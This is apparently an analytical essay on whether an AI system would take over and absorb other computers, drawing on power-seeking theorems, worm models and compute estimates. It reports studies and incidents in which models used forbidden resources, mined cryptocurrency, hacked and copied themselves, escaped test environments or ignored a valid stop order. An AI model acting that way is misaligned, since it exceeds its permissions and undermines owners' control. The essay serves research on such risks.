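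The Decoupled DiLoCo paper describes a trade-off in training a model across many computers. A system can keep all its parts in the same state, or it can keep working when parts fail or connections break, but it can't fully do both. Ordinary training prioritizes the shared state. Decoupled DiLoCo gives up some of it, so at any moment the groups of computers hold slightly different models. A mind spread over unreliable computers would face the same trade-off, and making it more reliable would mean that its parts agreed less from moment to moment.

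### Thinking in many places

A model trained on scattered computers doesn't have to run on them. Dozens of people contributed machines to train Covenant-72B, but at two bytes per parameter the finished model takes up 144 gigabytes, so it fits easily on one of the servers they contributed.

Running one model across distant computers is possible but slow. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token has to pass through the whole model before the next can begin. If the model is split into seven stages in seven cities and each link adds 50 milliseconds, a token takes at least 350 milliseconds, so 1,000 tokens of reasoning take about six minutes. Petals, a volunteer network that started in 2022, ran a model with 176 billion parameters this way at about one token a second.

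The same seven computers could work on hundreds of separate conversations at once, because each stage can process one conversation while another is in transit. As Amdahl's law suggests, adding distant computers increases the number of thoughts more than the speed of each one. A system could think a single difficult thought faster in one good data centre. P-1 had most of America's mainframes but wanted one good machine for much the same reason.

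### Where one mind ends and another begins

Philosophers disagree about what, beyond a fast connection, would make two computers one mind. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a mind can include things outside the head. Their example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while a woman named Inga remembers it. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked it up.

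They did not count every useful object as part of a person's mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it with him, can easily find what he needs in it, and trusts it without checking. They also suggested, less confidently, that he must have consciously accepted the information at some point. By the first three conditions, if a program relied on a library's database for everything and used its answers without checking them, the database would be part of the program's mind, even though the program only sent queries and the server continued to serve other readers. Critics such as Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object that a mind can depend on something without it becoming part of the mind.

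Another test, suggested by Vinge, is the bandwidth between minds. He thought existing ideas of good and evil assumed isolated minds connected by very low-bandwidth links, and that this would change once minds could communicate far faster than by speech. Human speech carries roughly 39 bits a second. About 200 million nerve fibres join the two halves of the brain, so even at one bit a second each, they would carry about five million times as much as speech.

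Otto's notebook is part of him by the other test but not by Vinge's, because he reads it no faster than anyone else reads. Vinge's test also works poorly for computers. Two laptops copying holiday photographs to each other may exchange more bits than the two halves of a brain, but neither uses the photographs to think. Bandwidth can matter only if what passes along the connection changes what the other side does next. Even then, a high-bandwidth connection may not be needed to feel like one mind, since Sandberg noted that people still feel unified after surgeons cut the main link between the halves of their brains.

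Suppose a thousand AI agents, all copies of one model, are writing a large program together. They keep their plans and results in shared files and send one another messages. Each agent can hold only a limited amount of text in mind at once, so it depends on the files as Otto depends on his notebook. The files are always available and easy to search, so if the agents also trust them without checking, the files count as part of each agent's mind under Clark and Chalmers's test. But sharing the files does not make the agents one mind, just as sharing a notebook would not make two people with Otto's condition one person. A well-run team would also not meet the trust condition, because its agents would check one another's work.

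By Vinge's test, the agents are clearly separate if they communicate in text. In Covenant-72B, for example, each token comes from a vocabulary of 262,208, so it carries at most about 18 bits. Inside the model, each layer passes 8,192 numbers to the next for every token, or about 131,000 bits at 16 bits per number. For each token it writes, an agent built this way therefore passes more than 7,000 times as many bits between two of its own layers as it can send to another agent.

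Copies of one model could also send each other these numbers without turning them into words. At 100 tokens a second, sending one layer's output would take about 13 megabits a second, which many home connections can carry. But if all thousand agents sent their output to all the others, each would receive 13 gigabits a second and would have to process 999 other streams of reasoning while continuing its own. Such a team would probably have to connect its agents closely in small groups and have the groups exchange summaries, and it would then count as many minds under Vinge's test.

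## Would a system take over other machines, and could it keep them?

A system might take over other people's computers even if it couldn't join them into one mind. Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally that almost any goal would give it a reason to do so, and other researchers have since tried to prove part of that claim.

### A theorem about keeping options open

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied agents in a Markov decision process, a model world with a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which determines the next state, possibly along with chance. A reward function *R* gives each state a number, its reward, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible.

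Suppose a machine can shut down for good, or stay on and settle permanently into either sorting files or playing chess. Its only goal is to maximize its average reward in the long run. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to the three outcomes. Shutting down is best in the two cases where it earns the 3, and staying on is best in the other four. Staying on is best more often because swapping the rewards for shutting down and chess turns every case where shutting down is best into one where staying on is best, and staying on is also best whenever file sorting earns the 3.

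The general result compares an action *a* with an action *b*. If the lasting outcomes that *a* makes available include a copy of those that *b* makes available, then, under a condition on how the outcomes overlap, every reward function *R* satisfies

number of permutations of *R* that favour *a* ≥ number of permutations of *R* that favour *b*

A permutation reassigns the same rewards among the states. With 999 possible jobs instead of two, and no two rewards equal, shutting down is best in only one in 1,000 permutations. Turner and colleagues concluded that in many environments optimal agents will tend to avoid being switched off, whatever they are trying to do.

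They also gave power a precise definition, as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × average over *R* of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*(*s*) is the most reward an agent can collect starting from state *s*, and *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much future reward counts. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent doesn't control where it starts. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the machine has a POWER of 1/2 once it has shut down and 2/3 when it can still choose between two jobs. With *n* jobs to choose from, its POWER is *n*/(*n* + 1), which reaches 0.9 with nine jobs and 0.99 with 99. Most of the gain comes from the first few options, so an agent might have a good reason to avoid being shut down but hardly any reason to acquire a ten-thousandth computer.

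The theorem by Turner and colleagues doesn't mention computers or any other resource. They only conjectured that optimal agents who care enough about the future would accumulate resources at other agents' expense. More computers usually give a system more options, but seizing them can also remove some. In one of their examples, a robot in a room with a vase tends not to break the vase immediately because it can't undo that. Likewise, a system that wipes a library's server to make room for itself loses whatever it could have done with a working library.

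### What the theorem leaves out

Turner and colleagues acknowledged that an optimal policy in a small, fully visible world is very different from a trained model in the real one. They also pointed out that designers try to choose good reward functions, whereas the theorem counts every permutation of the rewards equally. If the designers of the machine above give the highest reward to shutting down when asked, it doesn't matter that most other ways of assigning the rewards would have favoured staying on.

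Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits Bostrom's thesis into the claim that power would help agents with many different goals and the claim that they are likely to pursue it. The first does not imply the second, since a stolen car would help most commuters get to work, but few steal one. The argument that AI will disempower humanity depends on a particularly strong version of the thesis, and Thorstad finds that none of the thesis's leading defences establishes one. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, challenged attempts to formalise the idea mathematically.

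In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asked what an agent would tend to do if its desires were chosen at random. Gallow found that rationality alone would bias the agent towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that leave more options later, but found no bias towards acquiring resources as such.

The bias against chance is the least obvious of these. Suppose an agent chooses between nine options with certain outcomes and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes, and it assigns each outcome a random value between 0 and 1. The gamble is worth the average of two random numbers, which is seldom very high, so it is the best option only 3.6 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent if its outcome were certain too. Breaking into a computer is a gamble because the owner may notice, while renting one has a fairly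 predictable result. The bias would therefore steer many systems towards renting. It could also steer them towards getting rid of anyone who might interfere, since people are also unpredictable.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, found some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals but doubted that the claim would predict much. It is often impossible to tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. For instance, a hospital's records are more useful than a rack of fast processors to a system that studies disease, but much less useful to one that plays chess. Tarsney thought the claim would predict more about agents close to absolute power, much as Bostrom expected unlimited acquisition only from a system without serious rivals.

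According to the mathematics, a system has some reason to keep running and to keep its options open. Its reason to take other people's machines is much weaker, and depends on its goals and on what it would lose by taking them.

### Do language models take what nobody offered them?

Researchers have also tested how language models behave, since these models are not optimal agents with random desires. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a cloud service was about to slow down because its team had run out of budget, and the model could move credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, it could run a job on graphics chips by using an account with a larger quota than its own. The instructions did not suggest the shortcut.

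Each model did every task three times under each of eight conditions, making 1,680 runs in all. The models took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1 percent. How often they did so depended heavily on the condition:

| Condition | Runs in which the model took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut useful and permitted | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 0.5% |
| Rules about the shortcut vague | 6.7% |
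| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 1.9% |
| The same, with the task described as critical | 1.9% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 17.6% |

The models evidently responded to usefulness, as one would expect from instrumental convergence. The rate did not change when they were told the task was critical, but it rose ninefold when they had no other way to finish it. In most of the cases the researchers could confirm from the records, the model tried the official route first.

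The models took modest amounts. When GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short, it moved 500 credits and reported that finance would reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortfall, reported it and left the task unfinished. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had none, so not every capable model did this. In a small follow-up, reminding the Gemini models of the policy cut the rate on blocked tasks from 13 in 18 runs to 4 in 18.

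A test that gave models more freedom produced even lower figures. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) put seven models in charge of a simulated Linux computer and gave them ten maintenance jobs in a row, 2,800 in total. Another model looked for actions that went beyond what each job required, such as hoarding resources or collecting unnecessary data. It flagged 51 jobs, and human reviewers agreed about 40 of them, or 1.4 percent of all jobs. Before the human review, the average score for acquiring resources was 0.87 percent.

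Some of those 40 cases may have been mistakes rather than attempts to gain power. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, 5.6 percent, partly because it started on jobs further down the list before anyone had assigned them. Azarm and colleagues found that models overstepped much more often when a job was going badly. They did so in 8.7 percent of jobs that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0 percent of those finished within five. Each job allowed at most 25 turns, which leaves little time for extra resources to be useful. A system with a year to work might have more reason to stockpile them.

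Rates are much higher when researchers put models under more pressure. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave models a safe tool and a forbidden one, made the safe tool fail every time, and added pressures such as deadlines and shortages. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for choosing the forbidden tool was 79 percent. But the scenarios covered biological, chemical and computer security as well as self-proliferation, so the score measures how readily a model breaks a rule under pressure and is weak evidence of whether it would seek more computers.

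There are also a few cases that nobody designed. *RSIGym* (2026) reports that during an experiment in automated AI research, the model Opus 5 came across access to other models outside its budget. It made 15 successful requests, worth about six cents, before a monitoring program reported it and the researchers stopped the run. *Let It Flow* (2025), a report on training an agent called ROME, describes unauthorised actions that included using the developers' graphics chips to mine cryptocurrency. No one had asked for this, and the tasks did not require it.

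The ROME case fits the theory poorly, although it looks most like a machine seeking resources for their own sake. Mined coins would not have helped the agent complete its tasks, so it had no obvious instrumental reason to seek them. It may have repeated something from its training data or stumbled on an action that training had not yet discouraged. Opus 5's behaviour makes more sense as a means to an end, because better models could have helped with its research. Neither case involved anything like a growing collection of captured machines.

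### Can a model copy itself to other machines?

To take over other machines, a system would need the ability as well as a motive, and the tests of ability measure how well it can copy itself rather than absorb other machines. In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* divided self-replication into obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), obtaining money or computing power, installing a copy on new hardware, and keeping it running there. Each part had its own tests, and most of the 20 tests used simulated versions of outside services.

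The models did well when they had a clear interface. They could navigate a cloud provider's website, choose a machine of the right size and pay in cryptocurrency. They failed every bank-style identity check, and struggled to get weights past realistic security or to set up copies that kept running reliably. The best model scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 tests, and on nine when the institute used the hardest versions.

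In those scores, a test counts as passed if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 6.7 percent of the time has a 50 percent chance of passing. That success rate is good enough for a system that can keep trying unnoticed, but not for one whose first failure alerts the owner.

These abilities have improved quickly since then. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that on 11 of the tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, while by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. Models were still best at getting money and computing power, and weakest at installing copies of themselves and keeping them running. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) also found that models had trouble sustaining replication, partly because they lost track of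 what they had been doing.

Passing each stage separately doesn't mean that a model can complete the whole task. If it has a 60 percent chance of passing each of four stages, it will complete all four about 13 percent of the time. The tests are also simpler than the tasks they stand for. The AI Security Institute warns in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate outside the laboratory or would try to.

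Palisade Research has since tested the complete sequence, in which an agent had to enter another computer, copy a model onto it and start the copy, which then went on to further machines. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the success rate rose from 6 to 81 percent in a year. The target computers were deliberately vulnerable, as Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* points out, so the figure doesn't show how often this would work against a well-run company.

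In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), one model gained control of target machines more reliably than it produced working copies of itself. It refused in six of its 43 attempts and gained full control of the target in the other 37. It obtained the weights in 32 of these and started a copy in 26, but only six of the copies responded.

Real computers have not always kept agents out either. In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed within days of each other that agents had left test environments and entered other organisations' systems, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026).

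### Reaching machines and holding them

Computer worms, which have no intelligence, have already shown how fast a program can spread. On 25 January 2003, a worm called Slammer began infecting computers that ran certain Microsoft database software. David Moore and colleagues, who measured the outbreak, found that the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds at first. Within ten minutes the worm had reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable computers, and it infected at least 75,000 machines.

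The standard model of such an outbreak uses *f*, the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and *K*, the rate at which each infected machine infects others when nearly all of them are still clean:

d*f*/d*t* = *K* *f* (1 − *f*)

At the start, 1 − *f* is almost 1 and growth is exponential. Later, most of the machines that the worm reaches are already infected, and growth dies away. Starting from one infected machine out of 75,000, with a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, the model gives an S-shaped curve:

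| Seconds | Infected machines | Share of vulnerable machines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.001% |
| 60 | 133 | 0.2% |
| 90 | 1,500 | 2% |
| 120 | 14,400 | 19% |
| 150 | 54,900 | 73% |
| 180 | 72,700 | 97% |
| 210 | 74,800 | 99.7% |

The real outbreak slowed down sooner because the worm's own traffic congested the networks it was using. But it had the same upper limit, because Slammer could not infect the hundreds of millions of computers online in 2003 that didn't run the vulnerable software.

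For about two minutes, each machine that Slammer gained made the next one easier to get, as the idea of absorption requires. After that, each gain made the next one harder. A superintelligence could take over more machines by finding new flaws, which a worm can't do. That would keep working only as long as it found flaws faster than owners repaired them, and owners have AI to help them too.

Slammer also lost its machines quickly. It disrupted cash machines and airline bookings, which made it easy to notice, and network operators were blocking its traffic within hours. It existed only in a computer's working memory, so restarting the computer removed it, and installing a patch that Microsoft had released six months earlier kept it out. A program can take over a machine through one flaw that is unpatched when it arrives, but it keeps control only while the owner leaves the machine switched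 on, connected and unpatched.

The model can include this. Let *c* be the share of captured machines that owners take back each day, and suppose for now that those machines remain vulnerable:

d*f*/d*t* = *K* *f* (1 − *f*) − *c* *f*

The share of vulnerable machines that a system holds settles at 1 − *c*/*K*. If *K* is 0.5 a day and *c* is 0.4, the system ends up with 20 percent, constantly losing some machines and capturing others. If *c* rises to 0.5, it eventually loses them all. If owners fix the flaw in the machines they recover, the supply of vulnerable ones shrinks until the system finds another flaw.

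Neglected computers are easier to keep. The Conficker worm, which appeared in 2008, infected millions of machines and was still on hundreds of thousands of them in 2015. By then it was of little use to anyone, because security researchers and Internet companies had cut off the channels through which its makers could send it instructions.

Losing machines would do more harm to a single mind than to a worm. If such a mind ran on 1,000 captured computers and each had a 1 percent chance of dropping out on any day, it would lose about ten a day, and its chance of losing none on a given day would be about one in 23,000. It could store every part in several places, as Agora did, but then it would need several times as many machines to do the same thinking.

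### What there is to take

In the stories of P-1 and the Mailman, the only computers belonged to ordinary organisations. A system seeking computing power today would have to consider where most of the useful hardware is. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s. The H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so the total is about 1.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations a second.

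Nobody has counted the computing power in ordinary devices as carefully, so this estimate is rough. Five billion phones at 10<sup>12</sup> operations a second would supply 5 × 10<sup>21</sup>. One and a half billion personal computers at twice that speed would add 3 × 10<sup>21</sup>. Another 300 million games consoles and powerful graphics cards at 10<sup>13</sup> would also add 3 × 10<sup>21</sup>. The total is 1.1 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations a second, about three quarters of the figure for AI chips.

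| | AI data centres | Phones, personal computers and consoles |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 1.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations a second in early 2026 | Roughly 1.1 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Owners | Mostly a few large companies | Billions of people and organisations |
| Who meters their use | The operator, which bills customers or departments for it | Usually nobody, apart from the electricity bill |
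| Who can switch them off | The operator or the electricity supplier | The user, one device at a time |

In theory, then, a system that captured every ordinary device would gain almost as much computing power as one that captured every AI data centre, but in practice it would get far less. Phones spend most of the day in pockets, running on batteries, and few have enough memory for a large model. If a system captured half of all these devices, far more than any worm has managed, and used each for a tenth of the time, it would have the equivalent of 550,000 H100s. In September 2026 Epoch AI put the power of the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, at 946 megawatts, enough to run about half a million of Nvidia's newer chips. Those would be equivalent to around 1.3 million H100s, more than twice what the system would get from the phones, laptops and consoles.

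If a worm captured 75,000 ordinary personal computers, about as many as Slammer infected, and used them at full speed, it would gain only the computing power of 150 H100 chips. At two or three dollars an hour each, a common price in 2025, renting that many would cost between $7,000 and $11,000 a day. The rented chips would also be in one building with fast links between them, and their owner would keep them running. A system with some money and a way to open an account would therefore have little reason to steal computing power.

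Whatever a system captured would also soon be out of date. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total AI computing power grows at the same pace, a system that holds 1 percent of it and adds nothing will hold 0.4 percent a year later.

The data centres would be the most valuable targets, but they are much harder to take from outside. Their operators sell or allocate the chips by the hour, so they would quickly notice in their accounts if a large block stopped doing paid work. Staff also have to keep the cooling working and replace parts. Meta's training run for Llama 3 was interrupted about every three hours, which gives some idea of how soon a captured data centre would need its engineers back.

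AI agents that run a company's data centres already have legitimate access to the chips, the schedules and perhaps the meters. Opus 5 exceeded its budget by using what was within its reach, without having to break into a stranger's computer. An agent that misused this access could gain more in an afternoon than a worm could from the world's home computers, though the operator could still cut the power to the building.

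### Machines that their owners provide

So far, the most capable systems have run on hardware that people provided, not on machines the systems took over. Developers buy the chips, customers pay to run the systems, and companies connect them to databases because they want the results. Tadepalli's account of Anthropic's progress describes the hardware loop working this way.

For nearly any goal, asking for machines is easier and safer than stealing them if an agent can get a bigger budget by showing that it would use the money well. When the official route was open in Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' tests, the models completed 96 percent of their tasks by following it. Theft becomes attractive when the owner refuses, or when the system wants the machines for something the owner would not pay for.

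An owner who supplies the machines can normally take them back. The theorem about shutdown suggests that many systems would have a reason to resist. In SysAdmin, Azarm and colleagues sent the model a security alert partway through its work, with the correct verification code, ordering it to abandon its task. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 percent of runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 60 to 70 percent.

Claude took the alert for an attempt to trick it, because the order came in an ordinary user's message, and GPT-5.2 asked for proof that it was genuine. Neither explanation involved wanting to keep the computer. Some suspicion of this kind is desirable, since a criminal could easily hijack a model that obeyed anyone who knew a code. Still, the machine's owner gave a valid order and the model kept working. That matters less while the owner can close the account or turn off the computer without the model's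 cooperation, and much more if the model also runs on somebody else's machines.

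## Why the outcome is treated as close to inevitable

Owners can still switch off their machines, and people could decide never to build more capable ones. In his 1993 essay, Vinge argued that such a decision would not hold. The argument takes up a single paragraph and has three premises:

1. Technology can produce greater-than-human intelligence.
2. Every advance in automation gives whoever has it an economic, military or even artistic advantage.
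3. The advantage is so attractive that a law or custom against such advances only ensures that somebody else makes them first.

Vinge concluded that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He thought progress would continue even if every government in the world understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it".

### How far Vinge's argument reaches

Vinge was not certain that superhuman intelligence is possible. He took seriously the arguments of the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle against thinking machines, and the conjecture that a single neuron computes far more than most researchers believe. Saying that something "can" be built may also mean only that no law of nature prevents it. People can build a city on the Moon in that sense, but nobody has paid for one. Superhuman intelligence will be built only if each step towards it is worth the cost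 to whoever takes it. AI has met this condition so far, because companies sell each model to help pay for the next.

The claim about competitive advantage fits badly with Vinge's statement, in the same essay, that a superhuman machine would not be humankind's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. A machine that nobody controls may not give its owner an advantage. Competition therefore explains why people would keep improving automation, but a competitor who agreed with Vinge about the danger would have good reason to stop just before creating a superhuman machine. Vinge's best answer is that nobody may know when they have reached that point. He expected the decisive event to surprise even the researchers responsible, who would think they were "just tweaking some parameters".

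The claim about bans assumes that someone else will always be willing and able to go ahead. This was easier to believe when a research group could do leading work on a few workstations. Training a leading model now takes a vast data centre, so a ban would have to cover far fewer organisations, though some are in rival countries.

Even if the argument succeeds, it covers superhuman intelligence by any route. Vinge's prediction would come true if biologists improved the human brain, or if a network and its users woke up together, without any machine taking in another. Absorption needs at least four further premises:

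4. A superhuman system wants more computers than people give it.
5. It can get them despite their owners and any rival systems.
6. It does better by joining them into one mind than by renting them or running copies on them.
7. It can keep them long enough for each gain to help with the next.

Competition between people does not support any of these claims, and it counts against the claim that a system could overcome its rivals. If every ban lets another group take the lead, several groups must be close behind the leader, and each would have a capable system guarding its own computers.

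Vinge called the singularity an inevitable consequence of human competitiveness and the possibilities of technology. But he added that people start the process, as small things trigger an avalanche, and have "the freedom to establish initial conditions". He thought superhuman intelligence would come, but that people could influence the form it took. A system that grows by absorbing databases and computer networks is one possible form.

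### Many routes and long trends

Vinge saw the number of routes to superhuman intelligence as a further reason for confidence. If each of his four routes had a 50 percent chance of success and they were independent, at least one would succeed 94 percent of the time. But Vinge noted that the three routes involving computers depend largely on better hardware. If hardware had a 62.5 percent chance of becoming good enough, and each of those three routes then had an 80 percent chance of success, each would still have a 50 percent chance overall. But they would tend to fail together, so the chance that at least one of the four succeeds would fall to 81 percent.

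Adding more routes to superintelligence also reduces the share that involve absorption. People with improved brains would have no particular need to take over other people's computers, and a network that becomes intelligent as a whole would already contain most of what it could absorb. Someone who thinks the singularity is more likely because of these routes should not become equally confident that one machine will absorb the others.

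Ray Kurzweil's argument from trends, as summarised in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller, 2020), is that computing power has doubled about every two years since 1970 and will go on growing exponentially for some time. Kurzweil predicted that supercomputers would match the capacity of the human brain by 2010, that people would be able to upload their minds by 2030, and that the singularity would occur by 2045. Doubling every two years from 1970 to 2045 multiplies computing power by about 190 billion. Kurzweil expected the growth to outlast any one kind of chip, because it had already continued when transistors replaced vacuum tubes and when integrated circuits replaced single transistors.

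The prediction about supercomputers was nearly right. In 2011, the fastest one passed 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, a figure Kurzweil used for the brain. But no computer of 2011 was anywhere near as intelligent as a person, which illustrates what Müller called the obvious weakness of equating intelligence with processing power. Müller still thought Kurzweil was right that people tend to underestimate exponential growth.

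Technological progress also depends on people continuing to pay for it. Vinge (2007) gave the example of space travel in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*. Engineers achieved a great deal between 1957 and about 1980, but putting a kilogram into low orbit still cost $5,000 to $10,000 for the next 25 years. Someone extrapolating from the Apollo programme would have expected holidays on the Moon. That price was not a physical limit, and companies have since lowered it with reusable rockets.

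Even a perfectly reliable trend in computing would not favour absorption. If everyone's computers double in speed every two years, one system's share of the world's computing power stays the same, and it can think faster without absorbing anything.

### Would expanding systems outlast the others?

Another argument relies on selection. Systems that expand will come to outnumber or outweigh those that don't, whatever the goals of most systems. Suppose 1,000 systems start with one computer each, and only one of them expands, doubling its holdings every year. After ten years it has 1,024 computers, slightly more than the 999 held by all the others. After fifteen years it has 32,768, or 97 percent of the total.

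The argument is attractive because it requires only one unusual system. Dan Hendrycks made a broader version of it in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), where he predicts that competition between companies and between armies will favour AI agents that replace people, deceive them and gain power.

Selection favours whatever holds the most computers, but the winner need not use them as one mind. More than three billion years of selection on Earth have produced millions of species instead of a single organism. Bacteria have spread almost everywhere by dividing, which avoids the problem of keeping all the parts of a growing body supplied and coordinated. Separate copies of a program would have a similar advantage over one mind spread across the same machines.

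Selection also depends on the people who control the hardware. At present, a model usually gets more hardware because customers pay to use it, and a program that takes machines without permission risks removal. If owners had a 50 percent chance each year of finding and shutting down the expanding system in the example, its chance of surviving ten years would be about one in 1,000. But if people kept releasing such systems, a thousand attempts would leave about one survivor on average. Selection therefore makes absorption more likely only if new systems keep trying to expand and owners often fail to stop them.

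Instrumental convergence is supposed to explain why most systems would take other people's computers, but the theorems about power-seeking offer little support for this claim.

### Multiplying the steps

Each step towards absorption can seem likely while the whole remains unlikely. Suppose someone gives every step an 80 percent chance, assuming that all the earlier ones have happened:

| Step | Chance of getting this far |
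|---|---|
| People build a superhuman AI system | 80% |
| It wants more computers than people give it | 64% |
| It can get them | 51% |
| It joins them into one mind | 41% |
| It keeps them long enough to go on growing | 33% |

A story about absorption makes each event plausible, so a reader can finish it believing that the ending is probable. But someone who accepted all these figures should expect the process to stop before the end two times out of three.

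Multiplying can also mislead, because the later steps might be much more likely once the earlier ones have happened. A system that could break into millions of computers, for example, would probably be good at hiding there. If each of the last four steps had a 95 percent chance given the steps before it, the result would be 65 percent. Dividing almost any event into enough steps, or ignoring other ways it could happen, can also make it look unlikely.

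Repeated attempts matter even more. If ten systems each had an independent 33 percent chance, at least one would succeed 98 percent of the time. This is the best argument that whatever can happen will. But it works only if the steps depend on luck, such as whether a particular owner has installed a patch. If the doubt is whether scattered computers can form an effective single mind at all, the answer is probably the same for every system, and ten attempts are hardly better than one.

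In an interview around 2012, an AI researcher made a calculation of this kind for a human-level AI that could modify itself and that nobody had proved safe. The researcher multiplied five rough probabilities to estimate the chance that it would cause human extinction. The AI would need to have long-term goals of its own (0.1), lack a social upbringing that discouraged bad behaviour (0.1), work out how to use spare computing power on the Internet (0.9), have a goal that was very bad for people (0.5), and have no equally capable peers (0.1). The product is 0.00045, which the researcher raised to about 0.001 to allow for other scenarios.

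The researcher thought finding spare computing power was by far the most likely step, and estimated that it would raise the chance of such an AI becoming massively superhuman within five years from close to zero to 90 percent. The absence of peers was among the least likely steps, because once someone has made the necessary breakthrough, it is easy to create and run many AIs.

The researcher was suspicious of the result because looking for factors that might reduce the risk and multiplying them together was bound to produce a small number. The probabilities also depend on the state of AI at the time. In 2012 an AI with long-term goals seemed unlikely because companies had little reason to build one, but they now sell agents that work on a task for hours.

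### Technologies that people held back

If Vinge was right about bans, people should rarely have succeeded in restraining a technology that offered a large advantage. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them now, although many others could have built them. Restraint worked less well for biological weapons, much as Vinge would have expected. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning them, then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

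In 1974, biologists voluntarily paused certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following year they met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules, which they later relaxed as the work proved less dangerous than they had feared. Human cloning has stayed off limits for longer. Scientists have cloned many kinds of mammal since Dolly the sheep in 1996, but there is no confirmed case of a cloned person. However, cloning gives a country or company little advantage, so it is a poor test of Vinge's argument.

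Training a leading AI model requires a great many specialised chips from a few suppliers, and inspectors could look for those chips as they look for equipment that enriches uranium. But a finished model is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy, and better methods keep reducing the hardware needed to train an equally good one. Developers also earn money from AI at every stage, unlike a nuclear bomb, which is worth little until it is finished.

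Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, challenged the assumption of inevitability in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Grace listed many valuable technologies that people had slowed or avoided, including nuclear power, genetically modified food and some medical research. For decades, US regulators prevented human trials of vaccines against a type of streptococcus, even though it killed about half a million people a year worldwide. Grace argued that AI could be slowed without a world government or an outright ban, because ordinary regulation, professional norms and individual decisions all affect how fast a technology develops.

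She also questioned whether the competition to build AI is an arms race that everyone must join. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company gains 10 units from having a superhuman system and loses 100 if it causes a catastrophe. If its rival doesn't build one, building the system adds 15 percentage points to the risk. The expected loss of 15 is larger than the gain, so the company shouldn't build either. If the rival does build one, much of the danger already exists and a second system adds only 5 points. The expected loss is then 5, which is less than the gain, so the company should build.

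If both companies hold back, neither gains by switching alone, and the same is true if both go ahead. Each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so a belief that somebody will inevitably build the system can cause it to be built. An agreement that each can verify might be enough to stop them. But real companies disagree about the risk, and one that put the added risk at 2 points would build whatever the other did.

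Historians and sociologists make a more general criticism of technological determinism, the idea that technology follows its own course and society has to adapt. In *Forces of Production* (1984), David Noble described two ways to automate machine tools after the Second World War. One recorded a skilled machinist's movements and replayed them, while the other, numerical control, followed instructions that engineers wrote. According to Noble, numerical control won largely because the US Air Force paid for it and managers wanted to take control away from the workshop. Factories would probably have automated either way, but people's interests influenced which method they used.

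The political scientist Allan Dafoe defended a limited form of determinism in a 2015 paper, *On Technological Determinism*. He argued that when countries or companies compete fiercely enough, those that refuse a powerful technology lose ground to those that adopt it. His argument is close to Vinge's, and is more convincing for broad developments over long periods than for details. It makes some kind of powerful AI seem likely, but does little to show whether that AI will be a single mind or many separate programs.

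Preventing absorption would also require much less than preventing superhuman AI. Governments already ban breaking into computers, and owners have good reason to meter their hardware and fix its flaws. A country that did not want to fall behind in AI could take all of these measures without giving up its own AI systems, and would probably want to.

### Signs that the singularity is not coming

Vinge's essay also described the signs that the singularity was not going to happen. Hardware improvements would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complicated design work. Computers would be very powerful, but nothing would ever "wake up". People would probably see this as a golden age, although it would also be the end of progress.

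By 2005, Vinge was presenting the singularity as one scenario among several. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005), he also described a scenario in which much hardware progress levels off and programmers have to choose between digging through old software and reinventing it. In the singularity scenario, exponential growth has to continue only until it produces humanity's successors.

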